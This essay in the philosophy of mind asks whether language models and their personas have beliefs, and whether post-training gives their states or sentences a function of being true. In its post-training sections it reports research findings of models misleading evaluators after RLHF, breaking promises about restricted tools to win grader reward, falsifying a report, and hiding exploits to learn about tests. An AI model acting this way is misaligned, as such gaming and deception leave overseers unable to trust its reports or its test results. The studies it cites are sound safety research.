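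Shanahan and colleagues' account is harder to apply to a plain factual error. They imagine a chatbot that says France are the World Cup champions because its training ended before Argentina won in 2022. On their view, it is playing a helpful person from 2018, who would believe this. But the chatbot was supposed to play a well-informed character, and the mistake came from the model's weights. They also observe that such an error tends to stay much the same when the user regenerates the reply, whereas made-up answers vary, as the object did in Twenty Questions.

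They were also writing about base models, and accepted that further training might blur the distinction between the model and its characters.

### How stable the Assistant is

Developers train a base model to play a particular character, a helpful AI called the Assistant. Marks, Lindsey and Olah argue in *The Persona Selection Model* (2026) that this training mostly refines a character the model could already simulate. Further training can change many of the character's apparent beliefs at once. For example, after researchers trained a model to use archaic names for birds, it began to state that the United States has 38 states, which was true in the 1880s.

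*The Assistant Axis* (2026) identifies a direction in models' activations that separates the Assistant from other characters. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) used this direction to change how a model described itself. They began with a conversation in which the model had drifted into presenting itself as conscious. When asked who it was, it called itself a "ghost in the machine" ten times out of ten. They then shifted the stored activations from its earlier replies slightly towards the Assistant, without changing the conversation's text, and the model called itself a "language model" all ten times.

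Beliefs about the outside world may be steadier. Beckmann and Butlin report a study by Sturgeon and colleagues in which models played historical figures such as Charles Darwin convincingly, while their internal representations of truth stayed largely intact. These representations changed more in *emergent misalignment*, where training on a narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, makes a model broadly malicious. This suggests that a model can play a part without adopting its beliefs, but that some training also changes what the model represents as true. *Many Are My Names* (2026), which breaks activations down into separate features, similarly finds that the Assistant's traits and identity persist when it role-plays, though many of the features involved don't affect characters in stories.

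The "opposite day" experiment by Lampinen and colleagues seems to conflict with the Darwin result, because playing a game was enough to reverse the truth direction they had found. The two teams may have probed different states. If so, only a state that stays the same while the model plays Darwin is a good candidate for the model's own belief.

The Assistant's statements can also shift during ordinary use. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) reports large shifts in GPT-5's stated beliefs and behaviour after debate and persuasion, while Claude 4 Sonnet was more prone to gradual shifts as it read and did research. The models sometimes changed their stated beliefs without fully acting on the change, or changed their behaviour without revising their stated beliefs. People do this too, but such mismatches make it harder to say what the Assistant believed in the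 first place.

### Who might hold the beliefs

The system may have beliefs of its own and adjust them to simulate other people. This would be efficient, because even people with strange beliefs agree with everyone else about most things. Suppose a network has to imitate 1,000 people, each with 10,000 everyday opinions, of which 20 are unusual. Storing everyone's opinions separately would take 10 million entries, while a shared list of 10,000, with 20 exceptions for each person, would take 30,000.

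Mistakes provide the best evidence that a model uses the same information for every speaker it imitates. Marks and colleagues imagine a story in which a character says that water boils at 50°C. The author may have wanted the character to be wrong, or may have believed the claim herself. If her physicists and cooks all say this, the mistake is probably hers. Similarly, if a model makes the same error whoever it imitates, the error probably comes from this shared information. The information might still record what people generally assume rather than what is true.

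A second view is that only the characters have beliefs. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (Keeling and Street, 2026) defends this view by comparing chatbots with a game of Dungeons & Dragons in which Roberta plays a ruthless queen and Callum plays a bard. We can predict much of the game from what the queen and the bard want and believe. But we don't need to count four minds, because Roberta's and Callum's own beliefs and desires explain everything the characters do, as well as what happens when someone breaks character.

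Keeling and Street think a chatbot's character has nobody like Roberta behind it. Outside the usual chat format, a trained model doesn't behave like a person with a secret agenda. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without that format, it treated the request as part of a computer file and continued the file. If only the character's beliefs help us predict the conversation, then the character is the believer.

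The separation isn't complete, however, because at least the Assistant's preferences can influence text that isn't in the Assistant's voice. In another test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to continue a user's message announcing the result of a coin toss. Heads meant the Assistant would solve a probability puzzle, and tails meant it would help poison a city's water. The model gave "heads" a probability of 88 per cent and "tails" 1 per cent. The base model showed no such bias.

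A selected-effect theorist has a different objection, which is that a flat-earther character the system plays for one conversation has no history of selection. Training may have selected the mechanism that produces the character, but that mechanism works properly when he talks as a flat-earther would. The function of his "belief" that the Earth is flat is therefore to fit the character, not to be true.

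The remaining possibility is that models represent things without believing any of them. An actor playing Macbeth represents a dagger in the air without believing one is there, and all of a model's states might work like that. The arithmetic network computed both answers and used the speaker's identity to select one. If the effect of every state in a language model depended on the speaker in this way, none would serve as the model's own guide to how things are.

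The comparison with actors is limited, because an actor also has beliefs about the stage, the script and the audience, and uses them to perform. On Millikan's and Papineau's theories, a system without beliefs might not even be able to suppose that there was a dagger. Neander's theory avoids that problem, but those who deny that a model has beliefs would still have to show that it uses no state the way an actor uses her knowledge of where the stage ends.

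### A flat-earther looks at the horizon

Unlike a belief, a supposition can do its job even when it is false. So for each state a system uses to imitate a speaker, we can ask whether the state must be true for the imitation to succeed, or only has to match what the speaker believes.

Suppose a model has to continue this passage: "The man on the beach had told her that the Earth was flat. She pointed to a ship 20 kilometres out, whose hull had vanished below the horizon, and asked him to explain it." In the model's continuation, the man will probably mention perspective, or say that a good telescope would bring the hull back into view.

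The model can use "the Earth is flat" as a supposition to predict how a speaker who believes it would answer. The supposition is false, but replacing it with the truth would spoil the imitation.

The model also needs a state representing that this man *thinks* the Earth is flat, and that state has to be right about him. If he were a geography teacher saying so only to test a pupil, the same state would lead to bad predictions. So a network might have beliefs about speakers even if it never needed one about the Earth. But if the man is fictional, the state can't be right about anyone and can match only what the author is likely to write. Even if he is real, the state might represent what he will say rather than what he thinks.

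Now suppose the passage continues, "She handed him a telescope, and he looked for the hull." For an observer 2 metres above the water, the curve of the Earth hides roughly the bottom 15 metres of a ship 20 kilometres away, and a telescope can't make that part visible. If the author is describing a real event, the man will see the upper part of the ship but not its waterline. To predict this, the model needs accurate information about either the Earth's shape or how distant ships look, and can't rely on the man's opinion.

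A flat-earther writing the same scene would probably have the hull reappear. So the state has to be true only when the author reports what happened, and the model must set it aside for other authors. Someone who imitates others would treat a belief the same way, relying on it by default and suspending it for particular speakers. But a network could make the same predictions without believing either of two pictures of the Earth, if it ranked them equally and chose between them according to the author. To distinguish these cases, researchers could give a model passages that offer no clue about the author, see which picture it used, and then check whether it used the same one to predict flight times and time zones. Even a default would favour the truth over majority opinion only if it stayed accurate where most authors were wrong.

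### Verdicts that ignore training history

Dispositionalists, who identify beliefs with dispositions to behave, don't think having beliefs requires a history of selection. Neither do interpretationists, such as Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett. According to *AI Wellbeing* (2025), interpretationists hold that to have beliefs and desires is to behave in a way that others can suitably interpret as rational given those beliefs and desires.

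An interpretationist needs more than predictability to attribute beliefs to a system, since a clock is predictable too. Wilder, in a blog post on the psychology of language models, says the predictions have to come from treating the system as at least roughly rational. One of his tests is whether a system's belief sums up all its information about something unknown. For example, once we know how likely a doctor thinks it is that a patient has flu, finding out whether he has it shouldn't help us predict her prescription. Wilder reports that strong models come close to passing such tests in simple decision tasks.

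Goldstein and Levinstein think that models represent the world, but that the evidence doesn't yet settle whether models also have stable dispositions to act. The models' behaviour in games suggests that they might.

Interpretationists also disagree about what to interpret. A whole model behaves too differently across conversations for a single set of beliefs to predict it well. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, assigns "quasi-beliefs" to a virtual entity tied to the memory of a particular conversation. Beckmann and Butlin think stable characters such as the Assistant are also serious candidates for interpretation, because a model can switch characters halfway through a conversation.

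If we interpret the character, the flat-earther believes that the Earth is flat. If we interpret the system that produces him, he is closer to Roberta's queen. A dispositionalist will probably agree that the system doesn't believe the Earth is flat, because it will plan a round-the-world flight correctly as soon as the user ends the role-play. A selected-effect theorist reaches the same verdict because the flat-Earth state was useful for fitting the speaker.

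Slocum and colleagues planted a false baking temperature in a model, which then relied on the claim and defended it. A dispositionalist should therefore say that the model more or less believes the claim, and an interpretationist will probably agree, but a selected-effect theorist has to ask whether the mechanism that stored it has the function of storing truths. The three theorists disagree more sharply about the network whose random weights happen to match a trained model's. Because the two would behave identically, a dispositionalist and an interpretationist should attribute the same beliefs to both, but on a strict selected-effect theory the random network would have none.

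Interpretationism comes closer to the selected-effect view when it considers a system's purposes. As Wilder explains, Dennett's method attributes to a system the beliefs it ought to have, given its information, capabilities and purposes. In the beach example, a network whose purpose is to predict text ought to have beliefs mainly about the man and the author, while one whose purpose is to give people accurate answers ought to have a belief about the Earth. The same conversation may fit both interpretations, so an interpretationist who wants to choose between them has a reason to look at what developers trained the network to do.

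## Whether post-training selects for truth, approval or human belief

In post-training, unlike pre-training, people and programs mark what a model writes as right or wrong, so a true answer can earn a reward that a false one doesn't. Whether this gives anything in the model the function of being true depends on how developers use the marks to change the weights, and on what happens when the marks are wrong.

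### How feedback changes the weights

The simplest kind of post-training uses the same next-token loss as pre-training, but on chosen examples of good answers. If developers choose accurate examples, the training data contains fewer falsehoods than ordinary text. But an error in an example still strengthens whatever makes the model repeat it, just as an error on a web page would.

Other methods use comparisons. A rater reads two answers to the same request and chooses the better one. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, developers train a second network, the *reward model*, to predict these choices. It gives each answer a score, r, and its estimate of the chance that a rater would prefer answer A to answer B is

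σ(r(A) − r(B))

where σ is the same function that turns a probe's total into a probability. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the chance is about 73 per cent. The language model then writes new answers, and training raises the probability of those that score well, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. An update strengthens an inner state if the state makes high-scoring answers more likely. Raters may never see these answers, so their truth matters only if the reward model has learned to score true answers more highly.

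*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, does without a separate reward model. The loss for one comparison is

L = −log σ(β [log(π(A)/π₀(A)) − log(π(B)/π₀(B))])

Here A is the answer the rater preferred and B is the other. π is the probability the model now gives an answer, π₀ is the probability it gave before DPO began, and β sets how strongly the loss responds to the difference between them. At the start π equals π₀, so the loss is about 0.69. If training doubles the probability of A and halves that of B, and β is 0.5, the loss falls to about 0.41. The facts can affect the loss only by affecting the rater's choice. If the rater had chosen B, the same formula would have pushed both probabilities the other way.

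For tasks such as arithmetic and programming, a program can grade the model's output by comparing its final answer with a stored one or by running its code on tests. Reinforcement learning then makes passing answers more likely and failing ones less likely, and strengthens the internal states that helped to produce the passing answers.

### A model trained by careful judges

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that post-training can give a model's inner states the function of tracking the world. They imagine a model that already follows instructions, and judges who compare pairs of its answers, considering only which contains more truth and less falsehood. Developers then train the model on these choices with DPO.

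Suppose judges compare two answers, one naming Canberra as Australia's capital and the other naming Sydney. They choose the first, and training strengthens the states that made it more likely. If one of those states carried the information that Canberra is the capital, it has helped the model succeed at a task where success depends on facts about Australia and not just on how people write. On Coelho Mollo and Millière's account, the state therefore has the function of carrying that information, even if the model sometimes makes things up. They think training for helpfulness and harmlessness has similar effects, because advice about a leaking tap helps only if it stops the leak.

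In *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, Grindrod objects that fine-tuning is too marginal to determine whether a system's words are about the world, since base models are impressive without it. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that impressiveness is irrelevant, because many simple animals have states that represent things, and a system could produce complex outputs without such states.

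Reinforcement learning in post-training now generally takes more computing power than pre-training, according to *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (Lambert 2026). The developers of Beam, for example, pre-trained the model on 6,144 chips for under four weeks, then ran reinforcement learning on about 10,500 chips for another four.

Reinforcement learning may change a network less than one would expect from the amount of computation involved. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) tracked features inside several models during training and found that they drifted slowly and only slightly, mostly in late layers and in features related to formatting. Adjusting those features directly recovered about 80 per cent of the improvement from reinforcement learning. *Select and Improve* (2026) similarly found that reinforcement learning can lead a model to apply different strategies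 from its pre-training data to different problems, and that choosing between strategies sometimes mattered more than improving them.

These findings raise a difficulty for the argument from post-training. If a circuit for recalling capitals formed in pre-training and post-training left it alone, the judges' choices explain only why the model's answers now draw on the circuit, not why it exists. Feathers probably kept dinosaurs warm before any of them flew, and acquired the function of helping birds fly because selection later maintained and reshaped them for flight. A circuit could acquire a new function in the same way, but only if post-training would have overwritten an inaccurate circuit or let it decay. Otherwise the best candidate for a truth-directed function is the connection that brings the circuit's information into the answer.

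Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that a model's functions depend this much on its training history. They imagine a model that has only been pre-trained but, by coincidence, has exactly the same weights as one that has also been post-trained. On their view, the first model would lack any functions that the second model's states had gained from the judges.

### Raters who are wrong one time in ten

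Real raters make mistakes. Suppose developers train a model on 1,000 comparisons, each between a true answer and a false one, and the raters always choose the answer they believe. They choose the true answer in 900 comparisons and the false one in the other 100, including one about whether the Great Wall is visible from the Moon.

Suppose one model always favours the true answer and another always favours what the raters believe. If the σ term in the DPO loss gives each model's favoured answer a 90 per cent chance of being the rater's choice, both models have a loss of about 0.11 on the 900 items where the raters are right. On the 100 items where they are wrong, the loss is about 2.30 for the model that favours the truth and still 0.11 for the other. Over all 1,000 items, the first model's average loss is 0.33 and the second's is 0.11. The second model could bring its loss close to zero by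 becoming more confident, but the first can't reduce its average by raising or lowering its confidence equally on every item.

What raters believe differs from the truth on only 100 of the items, and on all of those training favours what raters believe. Using perfect raters wouldn't settle what the model's states represent either, because their beliefs would match the truth on every item.

This training need not produce states about raters, because gradient descent has to work with states the network already has or can readily form. If a network has a state that tracks the facts and none that tracks the raters, the updates strengthen that state on 900 items and weaken it on 100. On balance, training keeps the state because it was usually true, so it can have a truth-directed function despite its failures. But if the network can also represent what raters believe, that representation does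 better on the disputed items and may gradually come to determine the answers.

It also matters why the raters are wrong. If their errors are random, no state of the model can predict them, so the model does best by tracking the facts. If three raters each err independently on 10 per cent of items, the majority will be wrong on only 2.8 per cent. But if the raters all grew up with the same myth, voting won't correct it, and the model can learn it.

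*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* concludes that fine-tuning redirects representations towards human beliefs. This seems right where raters make errors that the model can predict. Many base models can probably predict such errors, since they have learned to continue stories about mistaken people. The conclusion is less convincing where raters look up the answer and make few mistakes, or only random ones.

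Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described a version of this problem in their 2021 report *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. A network guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the security camera will show. Developers train a second part, the reporter, to answer questions about the vault using the first network's internal states. They can train it only on cases where people know the answer. One possible reporter translates what the network represents about the vault. Another predicts what a person watching the camera would conclude and gives that as its answer. The two give identical answers in training. But if a thief puts a picture of the diamond in front of the camera and takes the diamond, the first reporter will answer that the diamond is gone, and the second that it is still there. Christiano, Cotra and Xu found no training method that would reliably produce the first kind of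 reporter.

In this story the first network may correctly represent that the diamond has gone. Training on human answers could leave that truth-tracking state intact while giving the model's answers a different function. The reporter that predicts human conclusions also needs accurate states, because it fails in training whenever it misjudges what the viewer would think. Those states may well have truth-directed functions, but they represent the viewer's beliefs rather than the diamond.

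### Whether a borrowed connection is enough

Cojocariu objects to the argument from post-training even where raters are right. A frog suffers from its own mistakes, and a child learns the word "hot" partly by getting burned. In post-training, a rater instead compares a sentence with her own beliefs, and her judgement is converted into a number. Cojocariu concludes that the model's connection to the world derives from the rater's.

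Cojocariu illustrates this with settlers who take a language model to Mars. Their use of words such as "outside" and "heavy" soon shifts, because going outside would kill them and everything weighs less. The model keeps suggesting that they step outside for some fresh air until someone trains it on what the settlers write. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) makes the related point that models can access truths about the world only through the people who supply the text and the ratings, and these people can easily distort those truths.

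Coelho Mollo and Millière's uranium example suggests the reply that people borrow from one another too, though this reply works better for some purposes than for others. A pupil in 1950 whose teacher marks "48" as the correct number of human chromosomes may come to believe, falsely, that humans have 48. We would not call this a true belief about what her teacher thinks, even though the teacher's approval reinforced it. So feedback that depends on another person's beliefs need not produce a state about those beliefs.

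But the pupil had a capacity for belief before the teacher told her about chromosomes. She had used it to find her shoes and avoid hot stoves, and when people misled her about such things, she could often discover the error herself. Her belief about chromosomes can have a truth-directed function because the mechanism that produced it already had one. A text-only model has no such independent history, and in their 2026 post Coelho Mollo and Millière grant that its complete dependence on human mediation is a substantial difference from the biological case. The comparison with testimony shows that a mechanism with a truth-directed function can operate on borrowed information, but not that borrowed information can create such a mechanism.

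A sniffer dog is a closer comparison. Its trainer gives it a treat when it sits beside a suitcase that she believes contains explosives. Every treat depends on her belief, but the dog's signal is about explosives because the dog responds to their smell and its past successes depended on that smell. If the trainer unconsciously leans towards the right suitcase, though, the dog may learn to watch her instead. The treats alone don't determine which it learns. To tell, we need to know what the dog can detect and which cue came to control its behaviour. The same is true of a model trained by raters, which may have learned facts in pre-training that let it give the right answer without relying on what the rater expects.

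### When approval and truth come apart

Raters don't always choose the answer they would believe on reflection. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) showed that people and reward models sometimes prefer a well-written answer that agrees with a user's mistake over a correct one. Training on such choices can select for agreement with the user even when the rater would admit, if pressed, that the user was wrong.

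Post-training can also select for persuasiveness. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues gave evaluators a few minutes to judge answers to hard reading questions and programming problems. After reinforcement learning from human feedback, the models were better at convincing the evaluators but no better at the tasks. The rate at which evaluators accepted wrong answers rose by 24 per cent on the reading questions and 18 per cent on the programming problems.

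A model might do this because it no longer represents the truth, or because its answers no longer depend on what it represents. Kaiqu Liang and colleagues tried to distinguish these explanations in *Machine Bullshit* (2025), which takes its title from Harry Frankfurt's account of bullshit as speech produced without regard for whether it is true. They used the probabilities a model gave to multiple-choice answers to measure its internal estimate of whether a claim was true, then correlated these estimates with what it told users. Their index is 1 minus the size of the correlation, so it is 0 when the two are perfectly correlated and 1 when they are uncorrelated. The index nearly doubled after training on human feedback, while the internal estimates changed much less. The model seems to have kept the information but stopped reporting it, like the network that guards the diamond. However, the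 multiple-choice probabilities are also outputs, and may not capture what the model relies on elsewhere.

Replacing the rater with a program doesn't remove the problem, because a model can learn about the program. When the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that pursues the grader's approval behaves just like one that pursues what the developers want. To tell these two kinds of model apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) changed what models believed about their grader (*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*). They used saved copies of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement-learning run that included no safety training.

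They trained one copy on thousands of invented documents in which the grader rewards a certain style of code and users prefer the opposite style. A second copy learned the reverse. The measure was

grader gap = rate of the style when the grader rewards it − rate when the grader rewards the opposite

The documents had to describe a grader whose preferences conflicted with someone else's. In early trials that described only one party's preference, models inferred that other people wanted the same thing. A model that followed the grader might therefore have just been trying to please users.

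The tendency to follow the grader rose during reinforcement learning, averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks. The gaps changed comparatively little when the conflict in the documents was among users, developers and a fictional European law, so the models hadn't simply become more responsive to everyone's preferences.

In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed to finish the task. A late copy broke the promise 87 per cent of the time if its documents described the grader as rewarding task completion, and 9 per cent if they described it as rewarding honesty. The figures for an early copy were 40 and 24 per cent. Both sets of documents made the early copy break fewer promises than it had before, perhaps because they mentioned honesty so often, so the gap between the two conditions is more informative than either figure. A summary of the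 study, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), describes a similar result when models had to choose between falsifying a regulatory report and suffering the consequences of refusing.

The method also worked on models whose training the researchers knew more about. In a version of gpt-oss-120b that another team had trained to cheat on tests, the gap for one coding style was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 in the unmodified model.

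These results count against the idea that rewarding success automatically gives a model's assertions the function of being true. The late copy's honesty depended heavily on whether it represented the grader as rewarding honesty. But a model that adjusts its answers to what its grader rewards needs accurate information about the grader. If it represents the grader as rewarding task completion when the grader rewards honesty, it loses reward. Reinforcement learning may therefore have selected for states whose function is to represent the grader accurately, along with answers whose function is to win its approval.

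The framework that Apollo Research published with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research in December 2026 predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, including seeking reward. The toy model in *Physics of RL* also implies that sufficiently varied training can make reasoning about reward dominant, even if an AI model is very unlikely to reason that way at first. Suppose there are 100 kinds of task, each with its own useful trick. Only one kind of task strengthens each trick, but all 100 strengthen reasoning about what the grader will reward.

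Working out what is true is also useful on many kinds of task, so by the same reasoning varied training should favour it. The two strategies compete only where the grader is wrong or a model can satisfy it without getting the right answer. A few such tasks in a large collection may be enough to give the grader-pleasing strategy an advantage, as 100 mistaken ratings did among 1,000.

### Why models guess confidently

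Some false answers result from how people score true ones. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Adam Kalai and colleagues trace confident errors to both pretraining and post-training. The first cause is that many facts follow no pattern, so nobody can work out a stranger's birthday from other people's. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, many others probably don't appear at all. Their theory implies that a base model will then get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong.

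Post-training could teach the model to say that it doesn't know. But most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Even a random guess at a birthday, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, therefore scores better on average than admitting ignorance. Alongside the paper, OpenAI compared two of its models on a set of short factual questions. One was right 24 per cent of the time and wrong 75 per cent, and almost never declined to answer. The other was right 22 per cent of the time and wrong 26 per cent, and declined the rest. A ranking by correct answers alone would put the first model ahead.

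Kalai and colleagues propose telling models to answer only when their confidence exceeds a threshold t, and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for each error. If t is 0.75, an error loses 3 points. An answer with probability p of being right then scores p − 3(1 − p) points on average, which is above zero only if p is above 0.75.

Training rewards a lucky guess because it is correct, so truth explains why training strengthens whatever produced the guess. But training also strengthens the model's confident tone, whether or not the model had any information, so it doesn't give that tone the function of indicating knowledge.

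Mehul Damani and colleagues tried to correct this in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) by making models state a confidence, q, with each answer. Their reward is

reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose an answer has a 60 per cent chance of being right. A model that claims certainty earns 0.2 on average, and one that states a confidence of 0.6 earns 0.36, which is the most it can get. With an honest q, the average reward is p², so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. On questions that required combining several facts, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.37 after training on correctness alone and 0.03 after training on this reward, with almost no loss of accuracy.

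A state that produces these confidence reports is a good candidate for a truth-directed function, because training strengthens it when the reported confidence matches how often the model is right. But the state is about the model's own answers, and "right" means whatever the grader counts as right. If the answer key repeats a myth, a model that has learned to expect the myth should state it with high confidence.

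### Answers that a program can check

Mathematics avoids some of these difficulties. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) studies how much the outcome depends on a behaviour's probability in the base model. One of its cases is a competition problem about the number of pairs of whole numbers between −100 and 100 that satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. The answer is 117, which a program can check without human judgment. Training strengthens whatever led the model to 117, but if the model never produces that answer, it earns no reward to learn from.

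Rewarding correct final answers could also reward bad reasoning. The expression factorises as (3x + 2y)(4x − 3y), and the two factors give 67 and 51 pairs. The pair (0, 0) appears in both lists, so the total is 117, not 118. A model that forgot the overlap but also missed one pair would still reach 117 and earn the same reward. Over many problems, however, errors seldom cancel out like this, so correct steps lead to correct answers more reliably. When a state represents a true intermediate result, it therefore tends to earn reward because that result is true.

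A proof checker such as Lean is stricter, since it accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms by fixed rules. Unless the checker has a bug, a mistake can't earn a reward, however many people believe it. People can still mistranslate a theorem into Lean, so that the model proves something other than what they meant, but what it proves will follow from the axioms. Training with a proof checker is the clearest case of training that strengthens states because they are true, since it has no equivalent of the 100 items on which the raters were wrong.

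Programming is a less clear case. Suppose three tests check a program that is meant to sort any list. A program that stores the three expected outputs will pass, although it can't sort a fourth list. Training favours programs that pass the tests, even if they don't work on other inputs. Højmark and colleagues cite an evaluation by the research organisation METR in which a recent OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, hid exploits in its interim submissions to reveal information about the tests it would face. More thorough tests catch more faulty programs but can still miss some, since a program may have infinitely many possible inputs.

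It's uncertain how far a function acquired in this way extends. Rewards for algebra can't give a state about Australia's capital the function of being true if they never affected that state. A general mechanism is more likely to have a function that extends across subjects. If training on thousands of checked problems strengthened a habit of testing each claim before relying on it, and did so because the claims that survived were true, the mechanism might keep that function when the model answered geography questions. But someone would have to show that the model uses the same mechanism in both subjects, and that it isn't just a habit of checking whatever graders tend to check.

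Developers could also check results outside mathematics, for example by rewarding a forecast once the event has happened or training a robot on whether the cup ended up on the shelf. Coelho Mollo and Millière now regard some robot models as especially interesting cases, because training preserves their inner states partly for helping them choose successful actions. People still decide what counts as success, but when a sensor measures whether the cup is on the shelf, the reward doesn't depend on a rater's belief about the cup. That removes much of what Cojocariu means by a borrowed connection. The robot still has nothing at stake if it drops the cup, which would matter to Cojocariu, but selected-effect theories require only that past successes explain why the robot has the state.

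## Whether a model's sentences have the function of being true

A tourist asks a chatbot about a castle, and it prints "The castle is open on Mondays". She goes on a Monday and finds it shut. She will say the answer was wrong, and she doesn't need a view about the network's inner states to do so. The sentence may have got its function from the history of English rather than the history of the network. If so, it could have the function of being true even if nothing in the network has that function.

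### Why people keep using indicative sentences

In *Proper Function and Convention in Speech Acts*, Millikan (2021) treats a conventional act as a kind of copy of earlier acts, so if their form had been different, its form would have differed in the same way. People can copy by imitating, by being trained, or without noticing. For example, they learn how far apart to stand in conversation because the other person moves if they get it wrong. The form must also be partly arbitrary, meaning that another would have worked as well if it had spread instead. In *Language conventions made simple*, she adds that conventions spread partly through the weight of precedent. English speakers call a castle that admits visitors "open" because earlier speakers did, not because the word is specially suited to that use.

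Precedent doesn't explain why people use sentences in the first place. According to *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, Millikan thinks a linguistic form survives because it serves both speakers and hearers. Indicative sentences survive because they often give hearers true beliefs. If they were false too often, hearers would stop believing them, and speakers would then stop using them.

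How often sentences can be false before believing them stops being worthwhile depends on the stakes. Suppose that believing a sentence about opening hours saves a tourist a ten-minute phone call if it is true, and wastes two hours of her time on a trip if it is false. If it is true with probability p, believing it saves her 10p − 120(1 − p) minutes on average, which is positive only if p is more than 12/13, or about 92 per cent. Hearers also sometimes refuse to believe what they are told, as *Millikan, meaning and minimalism* points out, but a sentence form can keep its function as long as enough exchanges succeed.

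Millikan distinguishes the purpose of an expression from the purpose of the person who uses it. A hotel owner who knows the castle is shut on Mondays might tell a tourist it is open so that she stays another night. If she believes him, he gets what he wanted, but his sentence has failed to serve its purpose, because lies like his are not why people keep using indicative sentences. So a sentence can have a truth-directed function even if the person who produced it doesn't believe it. But the hotel owner has other beliefs, including beliefs about English, and it is harder to say whether something with no beliefs could use the same convention.

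### Copying by statistics

Grindrod argues that a language model's sentences could have the function of being true. The model's output depends on how people use words, because the model learned from a record of people using them for particular purposes. This distinguishes it from the marks left by an ant that happens to trace the shape of a sentence as it crawls across a beach. The model prints "open" where people would have used it, and people used it there because it served them and their readers. The word's function therefore helps explain why the model printed it, whether or not the model has any intentions.

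The chatbot's use of "open" seems to pass Millikan's test for copying, because if English speakers had always used "shut" to mean open, the chatbot would have printed "shut". Her examples of indirect copying involve people who train one another, but her definition doesn't seem to require that the learner understand what it copies.

Copying may not be enough to pass on a function. Some mockingbirds imitate car alarms. The alarms exist because they warn people about thieves, and the birds make that sound because the alarms do. But the song doesn't have the function of warning about thieves, because the birds would keep singing it even if it never warned anyone. A base model whose output nobody reads is in much the same position. But people consult chatbots, and companies keep running them, partly because their sentences often give readers true beliefs. Grindrod concedes that a word's function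 explains a model's output differently than it explains a person's, because the model's output depends on a massive analysis of past usage. That difference matters less if giving readers true beliefs also helps keep the chatbot in use.

A model is also trained on many novels, where "The castle is open on Mondays" needn't be true of any real castle. Millikan's example of a raised hand suggests how to tell which convention a sentence follows. In a meeting, a raised hand may be a vote or a request to speak, depending on which earlier hand-raisings it follows. The chatbot's reply to the tourist presumably follows guidebooks, forum replies and the sample answers that developers chose for post-training. If only the novels had been different, the reply would probably have been the same. If she had asked for a ghost story, the same network could have produced the same sentence by following the novels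 instead.

### Sentences nobody has written before

Many of a model's sentences are new, so it can't have copied them whole. Millikan's account allows for this because people can copy relations between things as well as fixed shapes. Chess players follow the conventions of chess without repeating anyone's game. In the same way, a new sentence can combine old words in an old grammatical form. The usual rules then determine when the sentence is true, just as the rules for bee dances do for a new dance.

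Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, start with a photocopier, whose copies mean what the original page means, even if the page blew into the machine by accident. They call this *derivative* meaning. They then imagine a program that replaces each name in a sentence with another name from its training text. Given "Shakespeare was born in 1564", it might print "Plato was born in 1564". This sentence is false, and perhaps nobody has written it before, but it is meaningful because the program takes its names from people's writing and keeps the grammar of the original.

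A program that picks words at random, according to how common they are, could also print the sentence about Shakespeare by luck. Lederman and Mahowald compare this to sand that the wind has blown into the shape of a sentence. Each word has a meaning, but nothing in the process connects them. A program that picks each word based only on the previous one does slightly better. It might print "Shakespeare wrote plays", but "Shakespeare" would influence "plays" only through "wrote", so Lederman and Mahowald doubt that the whole sentence means anything.

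They propose that a program's new sentences are meaningful if the program is sensitive to whether its training text is *intelligible*, meaning that someone could understand it by following the conventions of the language. Their rough test is whether the program would produce intelligible text if trained on intelligible text and gibberish if trained on gibberish, and language models pass it.

It isn't obvious that this separates language models from simpler programs. *LLMs and meaning (again)*, a blog post from the German supercomputing centre HLRS, objects that anyone who accepts that language models produce meaningful output will have to accept the same of simple word-counting programs. Grindrod answers that a language model has picked up on why people used each word, whereas a program that looks only at the previous word has not. The post replies that good output can't show that a model's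 hidden states capture meaning. That is fair, although researchers can also intervene on those states. A sharp boundary may not be necessary. Lederman and Mahowald accept that even a word-counting program produces meaningful text if it takes account of the last thousand words, since it will then mostly copy whole passages.

Derivative meaning explains how the sentence about the castle can be false, but not why it fails by being false. A novelist's sentences also have meaning, and they can be false without failing. To have the function of being true, the sentence must also belong to a practice that persists because its sentences are often true.

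### Names that a model invents

Lederman and Mahowald think that new names are a bigger problem for derivative meaning than new sentences are. They asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure and state true facts about that person under an invented name. It described "Marion Starlight", who wrote a pamphlet against the French monarchy, was involved in the committee that oversaw the Reign of Terror, and was later executed. This is apparently Robespierre. But nobody had called him Marion Starlight before, so the name couldn't have inherited its reference from the training text. The problem is even clearer if a model makes a new picture out of typed characters and names its parts, because those parts didn't exist until the model made them.

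Perhaps people's intentions give the new name its reference, but Lederman and Mahowald find a difficulty with each candidate:

- *The people who gave feedback in post-training.* Base models can probably invent names just as well without any feedback.
- *The makers.* One team might build a model to chat and another might build the same model to measure how probable sentences are. It would be odd if only the first team's model could name things.
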